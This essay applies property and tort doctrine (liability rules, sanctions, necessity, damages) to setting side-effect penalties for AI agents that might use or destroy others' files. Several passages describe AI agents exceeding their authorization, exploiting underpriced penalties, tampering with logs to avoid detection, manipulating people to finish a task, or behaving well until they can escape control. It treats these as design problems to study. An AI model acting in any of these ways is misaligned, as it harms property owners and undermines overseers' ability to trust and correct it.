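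Now suppose that smoke from a factory does $100 of harm to some neighbours and $500 to others, in equal numbers. The factory gains $400 per neighbour from running its furnace. If it has to pay each neighbour the average harm of $300, it will run the furnace, and its gain will exceed the actual harm by an average of $100 per neighbour. The court's errors cancel out because the factory, unlike the bicycle taker, can't pick out the victims whose losses the court will undervalue.

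Bargaining doesn't help the bicycle owners much. An owner could pay one taker to stay away, but another could then threaten to take the bicycle. If the owner took the bicycle back and paid $300 for it, the taker could take it again.

Ayres and Goldbart, in *A Critique of 'Tangibility' as the Basis for Property Rules*, reply that examples like these compare good property rules with badly chosen damages. In this one, an award of $500 for every bicycle would stop the wasteful takings. But with an award that high, taking a bicycle without asking and paying afterwards is no longer a real option. Henry Smith, in *Property and Property Rules* (2004), classes damages as a property rule, like injunctions, when they are large enough to deter every taking without consent. On this view, a penalty in an agent's reward can work as either kind of rule, depending on its size.

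If people could take things by paying a price set by a court, owners would also change their behaviour. Hylton (2005), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again*, expects them to invest less in what they own, spend more on protecting it, and plan less for the long term. In an office where agents could use up anything on a shared drive and pay for it afterwards, people would soon stop keeping anything valuable there.

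Hylton concludes that property rules are better when bargaining is easy, however much each side values the thing at stake. Liability rules are better when bargaining is very difficult and some takers value the thing more than its owner does. In between, when people can meet but often fail to agree, the choice depends on whether failed bargains or undervalued losses do more harm. An agent can usually contact an owner with one message, but bargaining is harder than it first appears if the owner doesn't reply for two days.

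### Prices and sanctions

A city that charges $3 an hour for parking lets anyone park if they pay. It may also fine a driver $300 for blocking a fire hydrant, but it doesn't want people to block hydrants even if they're willing to pay the fine. In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) calls the parking charge a price, because people pay it to do something permitted, and the fine a sanction, because the city imposes it for something forbidden.

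Drivers respond differently to changes in the charge and the fine. If the city raised the charge to $4, some would park elsewhere. If it raised the fine to $310, hardly anyone would change their behavior, because nearly everyone a fine can influence already avoids hydrants. According to a summary of Cooter's article on Living Economics, a teaching website, a sanction makes a person's costs jump at the point where behavior becomes forbidden, while a price causes no such jump.

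Cooter's advice depends on what officials know. If they can measure the harm but not how much of the activity is worthwhile, they should set a price and let people decide. If they know how people should behave but can't measure the harm of doing otherwise, they should use a sanction.

Someone designing an agent often knows that it should ask before deleting a stranger's folder, but doesn't know what the folder is worth. A sanction suits that situation. If the penalty for deleting without asking is 1,000 and the agent would gain 60 from deleting the folder, it will ask first, regardless of whether the folder is worth 20 or 200. If the penalty is instead an estimate of the folder's value, the agent will delete a folder worth 200 without asking whenever the estimate is below 60.

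### Rules and weights in a machine

*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) applies the distinction to software. To stop a self-driving car from running red lights, a programmer can write a rule that the car does not enter an intersection when the light is red. Alternatively, the programmer can give entering on red a negative weight, which the car compares with the benefit of entering. The coded rule works like an injunction and the weight like a liability rule, though an infinitely large weight would amount to a prohibition. The λ and β in the side-effect penalties are weights of this kind.

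Prohibitions are hard to program because ordinary rules have unspoken exceptions. People understand that they may run a red light to get out of the way of an oncoming truck, but a programmer would have to foresee every such exception. Engineers also can't easily predict how an absolute rule will interact with behaviour that a machine has learned. Lemley and Casey therefore expect most robots to use weights instead of absolute rules, and so to treat the law as a list of prices.

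They compare such a robot to the "bad man" in *The Path of the Law* (1897) by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court. Holmes thought that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it as a bad man does, who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethical rules but wants to avoid paying damages and going to jail. Holmes meant this as a way to separate legal questions from moral ones, and did not recommend living like that.

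Casey (2017) predicted in *Amoral Machines* that profit-seeking companies would build machines that minimise liability instead of following a moral code. Casey was fairly optimistic about this, because citizens could then improve the machines' behaviour by improving the law. But an agent that weighed only the legal consequences would also discount harm by the chance of being caught. If deleting a colleague's folder did harm of 100, and the colleague had a one-in-ten chance of tracing the loss to the agent, the agent would count the harm as 10.

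The small programs of the 2018 to 2020 experiments, which traded penalties against rewards, fit Lemley and Casey's description well. Today's language-model agents fit it less well. They learn from human writing, in which people mostly treat theft as wrong, not just as something that carries a penalty. Companies then train them on written norms. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains the values Anthropic hopes the model will have and adds a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI has a comparable document called the Model Spec.

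Training teaches a model these norms by adjusting numbers to improve a score, but that doesn't settle whether the trained model treats the norms as weights when it chooses an action. A child may learn not to steal by being punished, and grow into an adult who doesn't consider stealing even when nobody is watching.

Researchers could test the claim by varying what an agent gains from an unauthorised shortcut. If the agent weighs the norm against the gain, it should take the shortcut more often as the gain rises and as detection becomes less likely. The authorisation tests by Cao and colleagues offered agents tempting shortcuts, but an agent that took one may have weighed the norm and overridden it, or may not have noticed that the norm applied.

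Lemley and Casey's prediction that the difference between a prohibition and a price will be "utterly lost on robots" therefore seems too strong for language models, which can at least state the difference and apply it to a new case. They can also apply exceptions that nobody has spelled out. This is useful when a truck is coming, but it also lets an agent justify an exception it shouldn't make. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, agents exceeded their permission in about a fifth of runs, so a norm a model has learned is much less reliable than an injunction that people obey.

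A designer who wants a true prohibition has to put it outside the model. The system that runs the agent's commands can refuse to delete anything from another person's storage until that person confirms, or the designer can withhold the access key the agent would need. Such a barrier also blocks deletions that should be allowed as exceptions, but the designer can reduce this problem by letting a person lift the barrier quickly.

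### Whether irreversibility is enough

The law allows some activities that might do permanent harm. Every driver, for example, exposes strangers to a small risk of losing a leg. The law permits driving anyway and relies largely on damages after an accident, because banning cars would be worse and drivers can't bargain with everyone they pass.

It matters more whether the agent knows the thing's value and can ask its owner. Suppose an agent could gain 60 for its user by taking something that sells for 50. In the simplest case, the agent knows the thing is worth exactly 50 to its owner. Otherwise, it is equally likely to be worth 20, 50 or 200 to the owner. Asking takes time and trouble worth 2, and the owner agrees to sell if the thing is worth less than 60 to them. The table shows everyone's average combined gain, so payments between them cancel out.

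| What the agent does | Value known | Value uncertain, thing can't go back | Value uncertain, thing can go back at a loss of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes it and pays | 10 | −30 | 15 |
| Asks first | 8 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking without asking does badly only when the value is uncertain and the agent can't return the thing. If the agent knows the value, as with a packet of ordinary printer paper, it doesn't matter whether the thing can be returned. If the agent can return it, an owner who objects will get it back. In the middle column, the owner's answer turns a loss into a gain. The agent should leave the thing alone if it can't reach the owner, but a flat prohibition would be wasteful when it can, because two owners out of three would be glad to sell.

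On these figures, irreversibility justifies a rule against taking without consent only when the value is also uncertain. The law requires consent in the other columns too. A person who takes a stranger's printer paper and leaves the price on the desk has still taken it without permission. Calabresi and Melamed would say that the law requires consent to keep property rules from turning into liability rules, and Ripstein would say that the owner has the right to decide.

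There is also a practical reason to ask, since the agent may be wrong about which column a case belongs in. The printer paper, for example, might be the last of a discontinued stock that somebody needs for a set of matching certificates. Taking the paper without asking saves only 2, so if more than about 4% of the things whose value the agent thinks it knows really belong in the middle column, asking about all of them is better on average.

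Some permanent harms fall on people whom nobody can ask or pay. Calabresi and Melamed mention pollution that the present generation can bear but that leaves later generations with damage they cannot reverse. They give this as a reason for inalienability, under which even the consent of everyone now alive would not be enough. The argument depends largely on irreversibility, because later generations could otherwise repair the damage themselves.

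### Necessity

In an emergency, the law may let someone use or destroy another person's property without consent. In November 1904, a man named Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a storm struck. He tied his sloop to a private dock on Putnam's island, but Putnam's servant untied it. The storm drove the boat ashore, wrecked it and injured the family. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), Vermont's Supreme Court held that, if Ploof could prove these facts, necessity had given him a right to use the dock, and Putnam was liable for the servant's act.

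In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a Minnesota court made a shipowner pay for damage to a dock, even though it thought the crew had behaved sensibly. The steamship had finished unloading in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore or broke, while the wind and waves threw it against the dock and did $500 of damage. The shipowner had to pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The shipowner would have owed nothing if the ropes had broken and the storm had thrown the ship against somebody's dock without any such choice by the crew.

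Lawyers usually read the two cases together. An owner may not refuse, but the person who uses the property must make good the damage.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a similar example in 1978. A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard finds a locked cabin, breaks a window, eats the absent owner's food, and burns the owner's furniture for three days to stay alive. Few people would deny that the hiker was justified. Feinberg thought the hiker had still infringed the owner's right and therefore owed compensation. The furniture is gone for good and may have been an heirloom, so the hiker's justification doesn't depend on the harm being reversible, or even on money fully making up for it.

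Nobody had to pay in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). Geary, San Francisco's chief magistrate, had Surocco's house blown up during a great fire in December 1849 to stop the flames from spreading. Surocco said he could have saved more of his goods if he had been given time. California's Supreme Court held that Geary was not personally liable, because the danger threatened the public and he had acted in good faith on an apparent necessity. The house would have burned anyway, so Surocco lost little from the explosion beyond the goods he might still have carried out. Refusing to pay is harder to defend if a house would have survived, because its owner would then lose everything for the benefit of neighbours who could easily share the cost.

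The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* extends necessity to chattels. In outline, American law asks for the following:

- Serious harm threatens a person or property, and there isn't time for the ordinary course of asking or going to court.
- The interference reasonably appears necessary, with no less harmful way to prevent the threatened harm.
- The harm it does is not out of proportion to the harm it prevents.
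- Someone who acts to protect particular people or their property pays for the damage. Someone who acts to prevent a public disaster generally doesn't.

English courts have kept the defence of necessity narrow. In *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), the Court of Appeal refused to let homeless families stay in empty council houses, partly because it feared that nobody could limit an excuse based on need.

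In Feinberg's cabin case, no one could ask the owner first because the owner was absent. That doesn't explain the case of Putnam's dock, where his servant was present and in effect refused permission by untying the boat. If permission were required, a dock owner could demand as much as the boat, or even the family's lives, were worth for a few hours' use of a post in a storm. This is an extreme form of the holdout problem in the example of the town and its park, and the law handles it the same way, by replacing the owner's price with one set by a court.

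An AI agent's deadline would not ordinarily meet these conditions. Suppose an agent must submit a report by five o'clock and can only free enough disk space by deleting another team's files. A late report might lose the user a contract, but commercial advantage is not enough for a defence of necessity, and a person who broke into an office to print a bid on time would not have one. The user could usually have started earlier, asked for more time or rented storage. The agent may also have created the urgency itself by spending the afternoon on something else.

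A deadline can coincide with a real danger. Suppose a clinic's storage is failing, its only copy of tomorrow's medication records will be lost within ten minutes, and the agent can't reach anyone. The only room for an encrypted copy is empty space that another customer of the same hosting company has paid for. Using that space for an hour is much like tying up at the dock. The clinic should pay for it, and the agent should tell the other customer at once. If the other customer's files filled the space, the agent would have to show that those files mattered much less than the records, which it could seldom do in ten minutes without opening them.

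In both examples, the deciding factor is the harm that follows if time runs out. Calling a task "urgent" doesn't specify that harm. The agent also can't pay damages itself, so it should not rely on necessity unless its user or operator will pay them.

### Painting a neighbour's house blue

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, studied when people think it is acceptable to damage property without asking the owner. In their story, a wealthy stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. The ten requests range from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house, and include cutting down a tree, pouring bleach on the lawn and painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter.

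The researchers recruited 360 people online and divided them into six groups of 60. Five groups read about an offer of $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million. The sixth read that the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son if Hank refused. Everyone judged all ten kinds of damage and then said how much Hank would owe the neighbour. Another 100 people said how much money they would demand to let someone do each thing to their own property. The researchers used these amounts to measure how serious each kind of damage was.

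Participants found an act more acceptable when the offer was larger and less acceptable when the damage was worse. In the study's statistical model, a proportional increase in damage had about one and a half times as much effect as the same increase in the offer, so doubling both made an act less acceptable. 59.7% of participants rejected every case they saw. Among the other 123, damage had about five times as much effect as the offer. Each participant saw only one offer, so larger offers may have raised acceptance partly by reducing the number of people who rejected every case.

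An earlier report, *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), noted that acceptance levelled off at around 60% for money, however large the sum, but passed 90% when the son's life was at stake. This is close to the legal position. Necessity would excuse Hank for painting a house to save his son, provided he paid for the repainting, but not for painting it to get a million dollars.

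Many people thought Hank owed the neighbour half the stranger's money. Others chose an amount that rose with the damage, and when the offer was too small to cover the damage, many gave the neighbour the whole offer. Half of $1 million is far more than it costs to repaint a mailbox, so it resembles a price the neighbour might have negotiated rather than an award of damages. The 2018 experiments support this reading. In one version, painters painted the neighbour's house by mistake and Hank received $1 million for no reason. Most people still thought he should give the neighbour something, but usually only about enough for repainting, and almost nobody proposed an even split.

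The researchers suggest that people imagine the bargain Hank and the owner would have struck, and allow the damage if the two would have agreed. To test this, they asked 163 people about a case in which a stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint the house of Steve, a man chosen from the phone book. Hank can't contact Steve in time. He has also read about Carol, whose house someone else painted by accident. Of the participants, 42.3% thought Hank should accept and pay Steve, and 41.7% thought he should refuse. Nobody wanted him to pay only Carol, and 1.8% wanted him to give the money to charity. Charity should have been much more popular if people had been trying to do the most good with the money, but they thought Hank owed something to the person whose house he had used.

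Two further studies, with 727 participants, described the neighbour either as a reasonable person who would probably agree or as an unreasonable one who would probably refuse even if he stood to gain. Participants were clearly more likely to favour painting the house and sharing the money when the neighbour was reasonable. They apparently gave weight to an owner's likely refusal even if it was foolish, much as a property rule does. Vermont's court gave Putnam's refusal no weight, but Ploof's family was in danger, while Hank would only have missed out on a windfall.

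The stories are deliberately strange, the participants were mostly or entirely American, and they judged what was morally acceptable, not what was legal. In one small study from 2018, 74% of 24 people said Hank should take the money, but only 43% thought there was an ethical way to do so. An agent will also rarely have a million dollars to share with the property's owner, and when Hank was offered less, most people thought he should leave the property alone.

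Imagining the owner's answer is most useful when the agent can't get a real one and the matter is minor. If a colleague's misspelt file name is breaking a shared report and the colleague is on a flight, an agent could reasonably guess that they would want it fixed. Levine and colleagues warn that people may skew the imagined bargain in their own favour, for instance by deciding that a neighbour never liked his lawn. An agent has a similar incentive if its reward depends on finishing the task, because assuming that owners would agree lets it continue.

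## Whether legal damages can set the size of a penalty

An agent that has to guess whether an owner would agree may guess in its own favour. Designers could remove some of that temptation by fixing in advance how much each kind of interference counts against the agent. Courts already put figures on interferences when they award damages, and the argument for borrowing those figures has three premises and a conclusion:

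1. Damages measure the harm done.
2. A person who expects to pay damages will do harm only when they gain more from it than they will have to pay.
3. An agent that loses the same amount of reward will choose as that person would.
4. Damages are therefore good weights for side-effect penalties.

The weights in the published experiments were mostly set by trial and error, which doesn't explain why a broken vase should count for ten points instead of a thousand. There are usually reasons for the size of a damages award. The jury heard evidence before valuing the Mieskes' home films, the judges who upheld the award published an opinion, and the state legislature could have changed the rule if it disliked the result. Awards also rise, at least roughly, with the seriousness of the harm.

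The public record of damages is thin. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that people settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and that the parties often keep the amount private. The published awards come from disputes that someone thought were worth years of litigation, and few disputes over a deleted folder are worth that much effort.

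### Harm that an award leaves out

Damages match the harm most closely when the lost item is easy to replace, like a burnt banknote. *Tort Damages* (Arlen, 1998), an encyclopedia entry on the economics of damages, treats replaceable goods separately from death and serious injury. A family's only photographs fall somewhere between these two categories.

Market value leaves out what a unique thing means to its owner, as the Mieskes' case showed. If a designer based penalties on the market values used in ordinary awards, the penalty for destroying most of what people keep on their computers would be near zero, because lecture notes and family photos have hardly any buyers.

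Courts award no damages for some losses. Suppose an agent that manages a farm's irrigation drains a pond and kills the frogs. If the pond belongs to the farmer who gave the agent its instructions, nobody else has lost any property, so nobody has a tort claim. American statutes fill part of this gap, such as by letting governments recover for oil spill damage to wildlife, but each covers only certain kinds of harm.

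Suppose an agent updating a payment system makes a mistake that stops 50 shops from taking cards for a day. Many American courts would refuse the shops damages for negligence because their loss is purely financial, with no damage to their property.

Courts seldom refuse such claims because the loss is small. If a court let the shops sue, their suppliers and employees would soon sue too, and the court would have to limit who could claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability seems unfair. These concerns are about lawsuits, and they give a designer no reason to tell an agent to ignore a day's lost trade at 50 shops.

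One reply is to improve the law before using its damages to set penalties. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts allow more claims for economic and emotional injury when an AI model behaves much as a person would in committing a serious wrong. That might help someone whose files an agent knowingly destroyed. It probably wouldn't help the shops, because an honest mistake in a payment system doesn't resemble serious wrongdoing.

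### Wrongs that nobody sues over

Even an accurate award fully deters harm only if the wrongdoer is certain to pay it. Many owners never find out who caused their loss, can't prove it, or decide a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. The textbook correction is to divide the award by the chance that the wrongdoer will have to pay. If victims succeed one time in four, the wrongdoers who do pay should pay four times the harm.

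Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, gives the example of a firm whose work carries a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. By changing its methods, the firm could limit the damage to $5 million. The change would reduce expected harm by $10,000, so it is worth making if it costs less than that. But if the firm expects to be held liable for only one leak in four, the change saves it just $2,500 in expected damages. Multiplying the award by four brings the saving back to $10,000.

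Polinsky and Shavell (1998) conclude in *Punitive Damages* that courts aiming to deter should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

Suppose an agent would gain 300 by deleting files that have a market value of 50 but are worth 5,000 to their owner. An owner in this position wins damages one time in four.

| How the court values the files | Expected damages | Expected damages if the court multiplies awards by four | Would someone who counts only these costs delete the files? |
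| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market value: 50 | 12.5 | 50 | Yes, in both cases |
| Value to the owner: 5,000 | 1,250 | 5,000 | No, in both cases |

Deleting the files does 4,700 more harm than good. Awarding the owner's value would prevent the deletion without a multiplier, but awarding market value wouldn't prevent it even if the court multiplied the award by four. Using market value makes the penalty 100 times too small and the missing lawsuits make it four times too small, so the valuation is the error to correct first. Once the court uses the owner's value, the multiplier would change the decision only if the agent stood to gain between 1,250 and 5,000.

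For ordinary things, the harms that nobody sues over can matter more than errors in the market price. Suppose someone would gain 300 by taking a bicycle that its owner could replace for 400. The market price is about equal to the owner's loss, but a taker with a one-in-four chance of paying it expects to pay only 100. Multiplying the damages by four raises the expected payment to 400, which is more than the taker would gain.

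Craswell nevertheless thinks the multiplier is "almost never necessary". In the leak example, the firm's chance of being held liable stays at 25% whatever it does, but courts usually catch serious offenders more often than marginal ones. Suppose the change in methods also lowered its chance of being held liable for a leak to 10%. The firm's expected damages would fall from $15,000 to $5,000, saving it the full $10,000 with no multiplier. Multiplying every award by four would give it a reason to spend up to $40,000 on a change worth $10,000.

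A designer can't find the right multiplier by studying actual punitive awards either. Polinsky and Shavell discuss the tension between their principle and the law's emphasis on how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, writes that the US Supreme Court "has all but rejected economic deterrence" and increasingly stresses retribution, though state courts and legislatures have some freedom to differ. In *Jacque*, the case of the mobile home and the snowy field, the couple knew whom to sue, yet the $100,000 in punitive damages on top of $1 in nominal damages would make sense as a multiplier only if such companies had to pay for about one crossing in 100,000.

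An agent's penalty often needs no multiplier. If the logs record every deletion and each one is penalized, the penalty should equal the harm, and multiplying it would make the agent too cautious. A multiplier is useful only if reviewers miss some deletions. Lemley and Casey think that rare but severe penalties suit machines well. A 10% chance of ten years in prison may deter people as much as a certain one-year sentence, but it seems unfair to the few who serve the ten years. Designers need not worry much about such unfairness when the penalty falls on a robot.

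However, a larger penalty increases the incentive to hide damage. Suppose an agent that destroys files worth 5,000 could reduce its chance of being caught from 25% to 5% by tampering with a log. If the penalty is 5,000, tampering reduces its expected penalty by 1,000. If the designer has multiplied the penalty by four, to 20,000, tampering reduces it by 4,000. Improving the logs would be a safer correction than increasing the penalty.

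### Wrongdoers who cannot pay

Damages also lose their effect when they exceed what the wrongdoer owns. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident with $100,000 of liability just like one with $30,000. Such people may take up risky activities they should avoid and take too little care over them.

Suppose a precaution takes a firm $2,000 worth of effort and reduces the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. The firm should take it, because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. But if the firm has only $30,000 and must pay for every accident, the precaution saves it only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so the firm won't take it.

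Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes the firm pay only if it was careless. The firm then takes the precaution, because doing so removes all of its liability and saves it 10% of $30,000, or $3,000. If the firm had less than $20,000, it would skip the precaution even under a negligence rule.

Insurance could cover the difference, but the firm has little reason to buy it, because 70% of the premium for the full $100,000 would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory or require firms to have a minimum amount of assets before they start. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can shut poorer people out of worthwhile activities. Compulsory insurance also tends to make people less careful if their insurers can't observe how much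 care they take.

An AI agent owns nothing, so damages can affect its behaviour only through a company or user who would have to pay them. A penalty in training doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay, because the program can subtract a million points as easily as ten. But programmers often cap rewards and penalties to keep training stable, and a cap weakens deterrence in the same way as a defendant's limited assets. If the largest possible penalty is 1,000, the agent has no more reason to spare files worth 50,000 than files worth 1,000.

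A negligence rule may let the designer work around the cap on the penalty by penalizing the agent for deleting files without first looking for a backup. Looking is quick, so even a small penalty should be enough to make the agent do it, and the penalty doesn't have to equal the full value of the files.

### Disasters after which nobody can sue

Some harms are too large for any award of damages to deter. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company that made it and exceed any plausible insurance, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim.

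Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts make developers pay for such risks earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In Weil's example, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a drug with dangerous side effects. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some become seriously ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company took by using a system that turned out to be willing to deceive people. Weil would also hold developers strictly liable, as American law does with people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite.

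How well this scheme works depends on the number of near misses. Suppose a developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. If they expect 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can spread the harm of a $10 trillion catastrophe over those cases. If they expect only ten, the scheme can cover at most $100 billion of harm. Weil accepts that if near misses are that rare, the scheme would give developers little reason to prevent the worst disasters. A system that behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control might produce no near misses.

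The proposal would probably also need legislation, because American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. A developer could reduce its payments by training its systems to avoid small, visible failures without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan objects to relying on liability alone because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own systems, and society depends heavily on them to discover those dangers. Ramakrishnan would also keep negligence rather than strict liability as the main basis of liability, partly because negligence takes better account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. Both Ramakrishnan and van der Merwe's group want regulators to set safety requirements before harm occurs. Weil doubts that any regulator knows what to require, since nobody has yet found a reliable way to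 make the most advanced systems safe.

Agent designers can use part of Weil's idea without waiting for courts or regulators, because a penalty based on risk covers near misses. If an agent deletes an empty test database without checking whether it is the live one, damages would be close to zero, but the penalty would reflect the chance of destroying the live data. Estimating that chance would be hard, but much easier than estimating the risk of extinction.

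### Why an agent would not choose as a person would

People who might owe damages usually have other reasons to behave well. Someone tempted to wipe a colleague's files may expect to pay almost nothing, but will also think about the colleague's anger and their own reputation, or may simply believe it would be wrong. Lemley and Casey make a similar point about companies: bad publicity can cost them far more than liability. Present damages may be enough to restrain people who have these other motives. The same amounts could be far too low for an AI agent with no other reason to hold back, even if courts measured every loss correctly.

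The designer would also have to predict what juries would award, but Lemley and Casey cite research showing that juries disagree about how to turn the severity of an injury into dollars. They also warn that calculating the price of a harm can change what a jury awards for it, since jurors have been horrified by company memos that seemed to weigh lives against costs. Suppose an agent's log showed that it had compared expected damages of 12.5 with a gain of 300 and then deleted the files. The owner's lawyer would show the jury the log as evidence of a deliberate wrong, and the award might be many times larger than the agent had predicted.

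The designer then has to convert damages from dollars into reward points. Lemley and Casey note that many robots are built to maximise something other than money, such as success in surgery, so somebody has to choose an exchange rate. Suppose an agent earns one point for each completed task, and the average task is worth $300 to a user. At $300 a point, destroying files worth $5,000 should lose the agent about 17 points. But the right penalty is about 0.17 points if the task is a contract worth $30,000, and about 1,700 points if it is a $3 errand. A single exchange rate works only if the reward for each task reflects what the task is worth.

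An agent that is good at maximising its reward will also look for harms whose penalties the designer has set too low. Suppose it could free up disk space in any of five ways, each of which would do harm of 100 to somebody. The designer sets the penalties at 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, which is right on average. An agent that gains 70 from the extra space should leave everything alone, but it will choose the option with the penalty of 60 every time.

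More options make this worse, because the lowest of 50 imperfect figures is likely to be further from the truth than the lowest of five. Kaplow and Shavell's bicycle takers also exploited a court's errors, by choosing the bicycles it undervalued. But a bicycle taker sees a few bicycles a day, while an agent may compare thousands of options in an afternoon, and every copy of it may choose the same one. Losses that courts ignore are the extreme case, because the award for them is zero. An agent penalised according to awards would have a reason to move harm away from people who could sue and towards shops that couldn't, or towards animals such as frogs.

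Designers can limit this by raising the penalties they trust least. If the designer in this example had added 40 to every penalty, the lowest would have been 100, and the agent would have left everything alone. The higher penalties would also stop the agent from doing some things that were worth doing, such as causing harm of 100 for a gain of 130 when the only available option had a penalty of 140. That seems acceptable if the agent can ask the owner instead.

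Training penalties have an advantage over damages because they change the agent that made the choice. Polinsky and Shavell observe that punitive damages against a corporation often punish its shareholders and customers instead of the employees who were to blame.

Unlike damages, a penalty compensates nobody. Suppose a person gains 6,000 by destroying files worth 5,000 and pays full damages. The owner is then no worse off, at least in theory. An agent with a penalty of 5,000 for destroying the files would make the same choice, but the owner would receive nothing unless a user or company paid. The total gain is 1,000 in both cases, but without that payment, the owner loses 5,000 so that somebody else can gain 6,000. A designer who relies on damages to justify the agent's choice therefore has to arrange for someone to pay them.

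### Damages as redress

Many legal theorists think it is a mistake to treat damages as a price, as the argument so far has done. Under theories of corrective justice, including Ripstein's, someone who wrongs another person has a duty to put the wrong right as far as possible, and courts enforce that duty by awarding damages. The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky developed civil recourse theory, which holds that the law gives people who have been wronged the power to demand something from the wrongdoer and lets them decide whether to use that power.

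On both theories, the wrongdoer should not have committed the wrong, even if willing to pay for it. Lemley and Casey describe a similar "normative" view of remedies, in which the law would have stopped the defendant if it could, and compensates the victim because it is too late to do that.

An economist can correctly reply that people respond to damages whatever their purpose, which is consistent with both theories. A factory owner who expects to pay for smoke will produce less of it, even if the judge thinks of the payment as redress. But this effect on conduct doesn't show that the size of an award measures how strong a reason there was not to act.

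Legal damages can differ widely from the penalty a side effect deserves. If an agent destroys files belonging to the user's friend, and the friend forgives the user and doesn't sue, the user pays nothing, but the deletion is just as wrong. In *Jacque*, a couple received $1 in nominal damages after a house was hauled across their field, but that award didn't give anyone the right to cross the field for a dollar.

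If damages are redress, an agent shouldn't treat its user's ability to pay as permission. It should rule out taking what belongs to someone else before it compares gains and losses, except where the law allows the taking, as in an emergency. The amount of damages would still help the user decide what to offer the owner after a mistake. It could also help an agent choose between two harms when it can't avoid both.

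Disgorgement suits this view better than ordinary damages do. Courts sometimes use this remedy to make wrongdoers hand over whatever they gained, even if the victim lost less. Lemley and Casey explain that its purpose is to stop the conduct instead of pricing it. They add that a court can usually work out the gain afterwards more easily than anyone can predict the harm beforehand.

In the deleted-files example, the matching penalty would be slightly above 300, or above 1,200 if reviewers catch only a quarter of deletions. Like Cooter's sanctions, it can be set without estimating what the files are worth. This method suits deliberate takings but makes little sense for accidents because, as Lemley and Casey say, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian probably gained nothing by doing so.

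### The order, the factors and the amounts

Legal damages are usable for setting penalties when the harm is to ordinary things that people can buy again. An agent that uses up a stranger's printer paper should count at least the price of the paper as a penalty. Damages are often far too low for unique things, purely financial losses, and harm to nature, and an agent that maximises its reward will find the cases where they are lowest.

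The way courts rank similar cases is more reliable than the sums they award. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) found that people largely agree about how outrageous different wrongs are and how severely to punish them, but name erratic sums of money. The research was about punishment, so it doesn't directly show how people value lost property. But it suggests that a designer could discard the dollar figures and keep much of the courts' judgment about which cases are more serious.

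Designers should base this order on how courts classify cases, because the size of awards can be misleading. Awards in Texas may value a shade tree far above a much-loved dog, whereas the illustrations in § 222A compare cases involving the same kind of property, such as a hat or a car.

The factors behind that classification are the most useful for setting a penalty, because they apply even when nobody has sued. A designer can ask how long the 50 shops went without card payments, and whether they could have taken cash, even though a court might award the shops nothing. The factors don't supply numbers, so the designer still has to decide how much a week without a file should count.

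A designer can also test fairly easily whether an agent takes a factor into account. The designer could give it the same clean-up job twice, changing only whether the folder has a backup. If the agent deletes the folder as readily without a backup, either it never checked for one or its penalty for an irreplaceable loss is too small. The designer should be able to tell which from the log.

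## How an AI agent might rank taking, using, altering and destroying

Most people would probably rank using someone else's thing as least serious, followed by taking it, altering it and destroying it. Each step seems to leave the owner with less. If an agent runs a program on a colleague's computer, the colleague still has the computer. If the agent takes the computer, the colleague has to wait to get it back. If the agent alters it, the colleague may get back a computer that is unfit for their work, and if the agent destroys it, the colleague loses it permanently.

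Cases that break this order are easy to find. Suppose one agent runs its own jobs for three weeks on a machine that another team has booked, and the team misses a deadline. A second agent deletes a temporary file that a program rebuilds whenever it starts. The first agent did far more harm, even though it only used something and the second destroyed something.

Taking can also be worse than altering. A household robot that mends a puncture in a neighbour's bicycle tyre without permission has altered the bicycle, and the neighbour may have wanted a say in it. A robot that takes the neighbour's inhaler into another room for twenty minutes while it wipes the table returns it undamaged, but the neighbour could die if they have an asthma attack in that time.

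Taking, using, altering and destroying describe what happens to a thing, but people care mostly about what happens to whoever relies on it. Destroying is still usually worse than using, so a designer can make that ranking the agent's default. An agent that knows nothing else about a file should be more hesitant to delete it than to read it. It should reconsider if it learns that the file is temporary, which makes deleting it less harmful, or that it contains someone's medical history, which makes reading it more harmful.

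### Questions to ask instead

The doctrines of property and tort law suggest better questions:

- Whose is it, and has that person agreed, or could the agent ask them?
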